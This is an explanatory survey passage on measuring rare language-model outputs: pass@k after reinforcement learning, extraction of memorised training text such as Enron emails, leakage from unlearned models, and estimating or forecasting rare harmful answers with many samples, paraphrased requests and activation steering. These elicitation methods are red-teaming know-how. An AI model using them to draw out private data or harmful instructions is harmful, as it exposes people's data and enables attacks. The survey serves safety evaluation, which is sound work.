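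Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning, because there was far too much for people to read. The model checked each solution several times, and they reported results under both lenient and strict rules. Its misjudgments could still matter, particularly for the base model, which may have only one sound solution among a thousand attempts. AIME also has only 30 problems a year. The result is hard to reconcile with the hand-checked solutions, most of which were sound, though those covered even fewer AIME problems.

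Wen and colleagues also explain how training could improve reasoning that nobody checks. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a share c of the solutions are sound, and sound ones reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with probability β. The average score is cα + (1 − c)β, so sound solutions beat it by (1 − c)(α − β) on average. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the right answer.

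The argument needs each group to contain both right and wrong answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) points out that hard problems often fail this condition. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group has eight answers, 92% of the groups will contain no right answer. Every answer in those groups gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on other problems keeps changing the model's weights, and the model may lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

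Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on problems the base model failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO at both k = 1 and large k. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports better pass@k from a method that mainly penalises wrong answers and saves its largest rewards for rare right ones. So at least some of the loss comes from particular training methods rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

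### When the curves really cross

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the reported crossings are larger than chance would produce. The test compares both models on the same problems and requires the trained one to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger k. Of nine public models with answer limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had studied four of the nine, and the curves of all four visibly crossed.

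Failing this test is weak evidence that there is no crossing. For one of the models, Yang calculates that the experiment would have confirmed a crossing of the estimated size only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts per problem. In another case, with about a million answers in total, using 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems.

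The limit on answer length also affects the result, because unfinished answers count as wrong and base models tend to write longer answers. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

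Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts | Clear crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

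Some crossings are therefore real, but they are small and don't occur in every model. "Sharpening" is also a poor description of what happens to hard problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Among problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the trained model solved most of those it could still solve several times as often. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems whose success rate fell to zero.

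On those problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer and kept giving the same wrong one. Even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model, it still failed most of the problems. So these failures are probably not just bad luck in sampling.

Yang, like Yue and colleagues, used top-p sampling at 0.95. If training makes a correct step rare enough, this setting removes it, so some of the zeros may be caused by the sampler rather than the model. However, when Yue and colleagues tried a higher temperature, the base model still performed better.

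### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability would settle some of these cases. They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", under at least one suitable set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings, so failure with one prompt doesn't rule a capability out.

A model is "trying" to do a task here if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. A tester can check this by changing the question. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

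Suppose two models each succeed on 2% of draws. The first refuses to answer 98% of the time but is right whenever it does answer, while the second always makes a serious attempt. On this account, the first has the capability because it reliably succeeds when it tries. The second, which behaves like model B, lacks it unless some other prompt or setting makes it reliable.

Harding and Sharadin don't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. They say this depends on the capability, and that a single case of something like hate speech may be enough for concern. Their check also needs some adjustment for sampled answers, which can change even when the question doesn't. A tester would have to compare how often each answer appears before and after changing the question.

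They also suggest treating a model with especially complex software around it as a new model. This could apply to model B. If a program draws 256 answers from B and a perfect checker picks out a correct one, the combination solves 99% of tasks. It would then be natural to say the combined system has the capability, though B alone does not.

### Which success rate matters

Someone who asks a question once and relies on the answer needs a model with a high pass@1, and preferably a high Cover@τ at a high threshold. Model B is nearly useless to this person, while Model A is useful because they can learn which half of the tasks to trust it with.

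For someone who can check answers easily, B may be the better choice because it can eventually do every task, though it needs 50 attempts per success on average. If the check is sound, a working program is just as useful whether it came from skill or luck. But if the checker accepts even 1% of wrong answers, about a third of the answers it accepts from B will be wrong. And if checking requires an answer key, as with a multiple-choice question, the extra attempts don't help the user.

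A risk assessor has to consider how many attempts everyone who might use the model could make in total. If one attempt in 100,000 produces working instructions for an attack, a million attempts will produce about ten. Users who can test the results could then pick out the ones that work. A thousand failures in a row would do little to rule this out, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a success rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

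## Computing or forecasting small probabilities instead of waiting for a sample

A tester who knows exactly which text to look for can compute its probability instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. That probability is the product of the text's token probabilities, which a model can compute in one pass over the prompt with the text appended. This works equally well whether the product is one in ten or one in 10^20. If the sampler uses a temperature or a filter such as top-p, the tester applies it to the token probabilities before multiplying. The method requires access to those probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

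### A memorised passage that greedy decoding misses

Suppose a model has memorised a line. Given the opening words, it assigns the line's four remaining tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.95, but at the second step a wrong token has probability 0.5. Greedy decoding always takes the wrong token, so it never produces the line. Sampling produces it with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 32%, and ten draws have a 98% chance of including it.

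In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training document and compared its predictions with the next 50. The correct token ranked first at 49 steps and second at the other. Greedy decoding therefore never produced the passage, but sampling produced it with probability 16.2%.

Most earlier studies had counted a passage as extractable only if greedy decoding continued it word for word. Hayes and colleagues instead call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance of producing it at least once in n draws is p or higher. The passage with a probability of 16.2% per draw needs 14 draws to have a 90% chance of appearing. They checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 answers for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

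They then applied it to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the share rose with the number of draws, to a maximum of 9.04% for the 2.8B model and 16.07% for the 12B model. The remaining passages each contain at least one token outside the top 40, so they have probability zero under this sampling.

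Greedy decoding also extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, even though GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate under sampling at every number of draws. And greedy decoding can overstate what a user who asks only a few times will see. With Pythia 2.8B, it takes about 17 draws before 1.3% of the passages each have an even chance of appearing.

With enough draws, a model might also produce a passage that wasn't in its training data, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation on emails from outside that data. After 500,000 draws, 4.4% of the Enron passages had a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails. But the unseen emails came from a different collection and may simply have been harder to predict.

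### Memorised text that nobody will ever sample

Cooper and colleagues matched the two groups more closely. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the training cutoff of the model OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries written the year after. With greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. It could not have memorised the newer passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

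With 50 tokens to match, greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, whose text turned out to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues computed the passages' probabilities and set a threshold that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would exceed. After they subtracted that false-alarm rate, 2.64% of the older passages counted as memorised, more than three times the greedy figure.

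The comparison for books pairs each title in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. The threshold is the probability of the most probable 50-token passage in the later book, after quotations from older works are removed. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen.

By this test, the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book lies in passages that have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 draws. A passage at the threshold has a probability of about 10^−21 and would need the 3 × 10^21 draws mentioned earlier. At a thousand draws per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

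Calling such a passage memorised is a claim about what training left in the model's weights. The threshold of 10^−21 over 50 tokens averages 38% per token, and nothing in a comparison book that the same author wrote after the cutoff scored higher. Passages that do score higher must therefore reflect more than a general grasp of the author's style. The threshold has no known error rate because it is the highest score in that one book, and another book might have set it higher. That probably matters little for *The Da Vinci Code*, since 55.6% of it still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

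The model effectively cannot produce the passage, at least with this prompt and ordinary sampling. Shorter pieces of it could still appear. At 38% per token, a ten-token stretch would come up about once in 16,000 draws, but the Wikipedia test shows that a match this short is weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues also note that a different decoding procedure can recover low-probability passages with roughly the computation needed for 20 samples, so the enormous number of draws applies only to this way of prompting and sampling the model.

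### Models trained to forget

Developers sometimes try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a finished model by training it further, a process called unlearning. Most tests of whether unlearning worked have used greedy decoding. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead sampled 200 answers per question and measured how much of the targeted material appeared in the most revealing of k answers.

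Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the forgotten fact, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k answers. The estimate averages the highest score over every choice of k answers from the sample. With three answers scoring 0, 0.2 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three pairs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.67. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula is the same as the one for pass@k.

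The clearest results come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The tested model was LLaMA-3.2-1B, sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p filter. An answer scored 1 if a second model classified it as implying the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
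| Unlearned with GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| Unlearned with PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

LoUK looks nearly perfect when judged on one answer per question, but for 60% of the questions, at least one of 128 answers reveals the correct one. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget.

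The second row of the table weakens that conclusion. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet within 128 attempts it gave an answer that counted as correct for 62% of the questions. Those successes must come from lucky guesses or lenient grading. GradDiff and NPO leak more than this model, so they probably leave some of the knowledge in place. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less, so their rising scores are not evidence that knowledge remains.

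One of the examples has the same problem. The question, about a news article, is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, the answer from the model unlearned with NPO is about debris, but one of its 64 sampled answers gives the correct number, 669. One of 64 answers from a model retrained without the article also gives 669.

RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed themselves, samples answers during training and adds the revealing ones to the material the model must forget. Its score of 0.041 is far below what a model with no knowledge of the authors gets by guessing. One explanation is that RULE teaches the model to avoid the right answers rather than forget them.

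Leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of sampled answers when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it rose clearly without the top-p filter, even at temperature 0.2. A developer who tests with a strict top-p filter could therefore conclude that a model has forgotten a fact it can still produce without the filter.

### Behaviours with many possible wordings

Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one exact text. But a correct explanation or a harmful instruction can be worded in too many ways to list them all and add up their probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by giving five models 313 harmful requests and drawing 10,000 answers to each. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 draws, it had given at least one harmful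 answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

An automated judge classified answers as harmful or not, so its errors may account for some of the rise, as in the AIRBench test. Phi-4's lower figures suggest that such errors were rare, at least on that model's answers.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing so many answers. They draw from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is a thousand times less likely under the original model. In 500 draws, about 50 answers are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. With 500 draws from the original model, plain sampling would probably have found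 no harmful answers.

Adding a vector to the original model's internal activations produces the altered model. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe examples and on safe ones. The altered model can be kept close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates generally agreed with brute-force ones while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most runs will miss it and their estimates will be too low.

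The estimated chance of a harmful answer can also vary greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of almost every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. Thousands of samples from a single prompt can therefore miss behavior that another wording would produce within a few samples.

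Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel without altering the model, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in small groups and drop some from crowded ones. They keep each group's total probability the same, so if they split an answer into four copies, each carries a quarter of its original weight. This directs more of the sampling to unusual beginnings without biasing the result.

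They tested it on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about once in 80,000 draws. With 14,336 draws per run, the average estimate over 40 runs was close to the reference value. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10^−5, larger than the true value of about 1.2 × 10^−5, so a single run was nearly useless. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10^−5, and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues had one of 3.7 × 10^−5. The reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million draws.

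These figures are much less favourable to importance sampling than those its inventors reported, though the model and task were different. Liu and colleagues also found a practical advantage in sampling from the original model, as their own method does. When they loosened the definition of toxicity and reused the old samples, the importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low, while the best versions of their method were off by 1% to 2%.

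All these methods need access to the model's internals and a judge that can recognise the behaviour. In principle, a tester with a reliable answer checker could use them to estimate a rare success rate on a hard problem, but these experiments tested only unwanted behaviour.

### Forecasting from hundreds of prompts to tens of thousands

A developer may also want to know how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has written yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test on a few hundred prompts to forecast the worst result among many thousands. They first find each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour being tested for.

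The researchers convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and, for each one, calculate the share of tested prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten points. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts, they extend the line to find the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

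The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for 100,000. A behaviour that would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts could appear in about one in ten responses to some prompt after release.

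In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested four versions of Claude on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

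They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

These probabilities were for one fixed sentence per substance, because its probability is easy to compute. A model that gives the same instructions in other words would look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. However, a keyword doesn't guarantee that the instructions would work.

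The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. An attacker who learns from each failure changes that distribution, and so does a new kind of user. The forecasts also depend on the trend staying linear beyond the ten points used to fit the line, and a different test set can give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but that would be a much longer extrapolation.

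Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests, they accurately predicted the worst results among the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. They also split the paraphrases at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups.

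### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simpler version of the problem in which the true probability can be measured. The prompts are strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the model always outputs its most probable next token, so only the prompt is random. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token.

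They used models with one, two and four layers and eight types of random prompt. For each combination of model and prompt type, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to get reference probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that raise the target token's score, sample those prompts more often, and correct the estimate for the oversampling. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), can make an estimate without finding a prompt that produces the target token. It records the model's internal activations just before the output on ordinary random prompts and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part,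 which turns 65,536 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial sets that would lead to the target token.

Importance sampling did best and QLD came next. A fourth method, which fits a bell curve to the target token's score, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like QLD, because a search for an input that produces the output can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely.

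The ranking of the methods depended on how they handled estimates of zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, they scored the error as p/e − ln(p/e) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. To avoid infinite errors, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester facing a new model would not have.

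*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Its error score stays finite when an estimate is zero, and a setting controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Importance sampling often found no successful prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

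They also introduced a new method, GA-AMLS, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. In each round, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and replaces the rest with slightly changed copies of the ones it kept. If half survive each round, an event with probability 10^−9 takes about 30 rounds. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates. This estimate can be wrong if the fitted distribution is wrong, and some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible prompt.

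When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because most of QLD's errors were overestimates. So the best choice depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10^−9 appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this noise is small compared with the estimators' errors. A bigger limitation is that all these results are for single tokens, random prompts and models of at most four layers. Nobody has shown that the methods work on the long answers of a modern model.

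## Answers a model recognises but does not produce

A model can sometimes pick out a correct answer that it almost never produces. Similarly, people with a name on the tip of their tongue can't say it but recognise it at once when someone else does. When a model has this problem, a tester may sample a thousand answers, or even two thousand, without seeing the correct one.

### A thousand wrong answers

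In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about 1,700 questions each. The questions ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. Each has a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model at temperature 1 and used another language model to compare them with the known answer.

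For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list of candidates and scored every candidate in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another was the probability that the model, when asked, would say the answer was correct. The last came from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

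Here are the scores for one question asking Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Model's own check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
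| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong candidates make eight right-wrong pairs. The model is more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs. The right answer does better on the model's own check in five, and has the higher classifier score in all eight. Gemma produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 answers.

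In 9% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one. That is about one in six of the questions with no correct answer in the sample. In the rest of these, some wrong answer scored at least as high as the correct one, so the model may not know the fact.

On average, the classifier measured 40% more knowledge than the best of the other scores (14% more for Llama and 57% more for Gemma). The model's own check was always the best of the scores that don't use the activations. Anyone can therefore find some of the knowledge that direct questions miss by asking the model to judge a proposed answer.

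### What a trained classifier can show

"Never" here means not once in 1,000 draws, so the probability of drawing the correct answer could still be as high as 0.3%. Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter count of 7.2%, which includes only cases where the model assigns the correct answer a probability below 1%. That cut-off is too high to exclude answers that would probably appear in a few thousand more draws.

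The knowledge seems to be in the model rather than the classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test facts, so it can't have learned the answers in training. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. For the marriage questions, their figures imply an average of more than 200 wrong candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right answer first.

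The classifier isn't just favouring probable answers. The correct answers in its training data came from the model's greedy decoding. If the classifier had only learned to prefer such answers, it would give a low score to an answer that never appears in 1,000 draws.

It may respond partly to an answer's wording rather than its correctness. In training, every correct answer matched the wording of the database behind the questions, while the wrong ones were samples drawn at a temperature of 2. The correct answers the researchers added to the test came from the same database.

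Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that the visible text can be enough to judge an answer. In the usual experiment, a model generates answers and a classifier judges them from the model's activations. Ten simple features of the answer's text worked as well as the activations, or better, on data unlike the training data. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a related result, in which predictors built from several models' past answers did about as well as classifiers made for a single model.

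Even when a model does have the knowledge, finding it may not require access to the activations. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A classifier using the model's activations gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time.

But the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" also ranked such pairs correctly 89% of the time. The gap was smaller for invalid conclusions, but the logit for "yes" was still always higher. Subtracting a constant from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the classifier's advantage over the logits almost disappeared.

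The classifier results in *Inside-Out* are still decent evidence that a model's activations often contain information favouring the right answer, but not that the model can use it. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among those answers.

### Facts stored but not recalled

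Calderon and colleagues look only at what models write, without using classifiers. They tested 13 models on their benchmark, WikiProfile, which contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In a recall failure, the model has stored a fact and can produce it after reading the start of the article, but it can't answer all four questions about the fact without the article.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had stored 77%, and the 1-billion-parameter version had stored 15%.

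The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. To pass a task, a model must give the right answer in more than half of its eight responses, which usually means at least five. One pass in two tasks is enough for storage, but knowledge requires four passes in four. Suppose a model had the same chance of a right answer on all six tasks, so that seeing the article made no difference:

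| Chance that one response is right | Chance of passing a task | Fact counts as stored | Fact counts as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 2% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% | 79% |
| 90% | over 99% | nearly 100% | 98% |

At an 80% success rate, this model would appear to have stored almost all the facts but to be unable to recall a fifth of them, which is fairly close to the published results. The table shows that the two rules would produce a gap even if context had no effect. It doesn't show that the reported gap is spurious, because real success rates vary from fact to fact and from question to question.

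The results for rare facts have the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from little-read articles and 84.6% of those from popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. In the table, however, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% hardly changes the share of stored facts but lowers the share of known facts by 19 points. A general drop in accuracy on rare facts could therefore explain much of the pattern.

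Comparing direct and reverse questions is more convincing because the same rule applies to both. In the Oasis example, the direct question asks where the band first played, and the reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones.

When given four options to choose from, all 13 models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. The models could therefore recognise many answers that they failed to produce. This conclusion assumes that the wrong options were equally plausible in both directions.

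A model can fail a recall test on a question it sometimes answers correctly. If it answers correctly 30% of the time, it will usually fail the test, but eight responses have a 94% chance of including a right answer. WikiProfile's recall failures therefore include both facts that a tester would find in a few responses and facts that the model almost never produces when asked directly.

### How reasoning brings facts back

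Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not know directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. With reasoning on, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall only 11–12% of all the facts.

This is surprising, because remembering where a band first played takes no logical steps. In the models trained to reason, the right answer became the usual one more often. Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning merely makes answers more varied, but that would only give more questions at least one right answer, without making the right answer the usual one.

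Most of the Gemma 3 models behaved differently. They had no special training in reasoning, only an instruction to think step by step. They got at least one right answer on more questions, but there were fewer questions that they answered correctly in most attempts. For these models, reasoning seems to work more like varied sampling.

Reasoning can make an answer much more likely because it changes the text that comes before the answer. If q is the question, a the answer and r a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of reaching a is

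P(a) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r), summed over every possible r.

Suppose the model, when asked the question about Oasis directly, answers "the Boardwalk" once in a million times. If it reasons before answering, mentions Manchester's music clubs in 40% of samples, and then gives the right answer 90% of the time, it will be right in at least 36% of samples overall. A tester would then need seven samples, rather than about three million direct answers, for a 95% chance of seeing the right answer.

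Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. But when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Choosing reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

A test can underestimate what a model has stored even when reasoning is switched on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models' default reasoning was not the best for recalling facts, and further training improved their recall.

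### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models much less help. They asked 16 models questions from three English collections, using greedy decoding, then asked again with the first token of the correct answer already filled in. They left out questions with one-token answers, since the hint would have given away the whole answer.

The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, but every model gained more than three right answers for each one it lost.

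A hint of one token can have such a large effect because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the correct first token has a probability of 0.001%, and the rest of the answer follows it with a probability of 80%. The model then produces the whole answer about eight times in a million, and a tester needs roughly 375,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester supplies the first token, the model completes the answer correctly 80% of the time.

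The hint can also help a model that doesn't know the answer. Sok and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P and guesses Paris. The hint helped more when the token contained more letters, so some of the benefit comes from the information in the hint.

Controls show that the token has to be the right one. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points on most of the question sets. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", barely changed accuracy in the one model tested. But a model that was only good at guessing from a first letter would give the same results.

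Sok and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on four models. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and tested each question once with the first token of its own answer as a hint and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions whose correct first token would be excluded by top-p sampling at 0.95. The main comparison covers cases where the model assigned the two tokens similar probabilities as the start of the answer. Each token served once as the right hint and once as the wrong one, so any effect of the token alone cancelled out.

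Either hint usually made the model change its answer, but the model continued more confidently after the right hint in 60% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. Sorting answers into narrower types, such as cities instead of places, lowered this rate only slightly in the one model they checked.

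This is evidence of weak recognition. A tester would see a rate of 67% if confidence identified the right hint for a third of the questions and was random for the rest.

The hint and reasoning tend to correct the same errors. Of the errors that the hint corrected in Llama-3.1 8B, 77% also had at least one right answer in 16 attempts with reasoning, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. Sok and colleagues treat one such success as a sign that the model has stored the fact, though one success in 16 attempts could be a lucky guess. They attribute this rule to Calderon and colleagues, who instead test storage without reasoning and require more than half of the gradable responses to be right.

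### More draws or a different prompt

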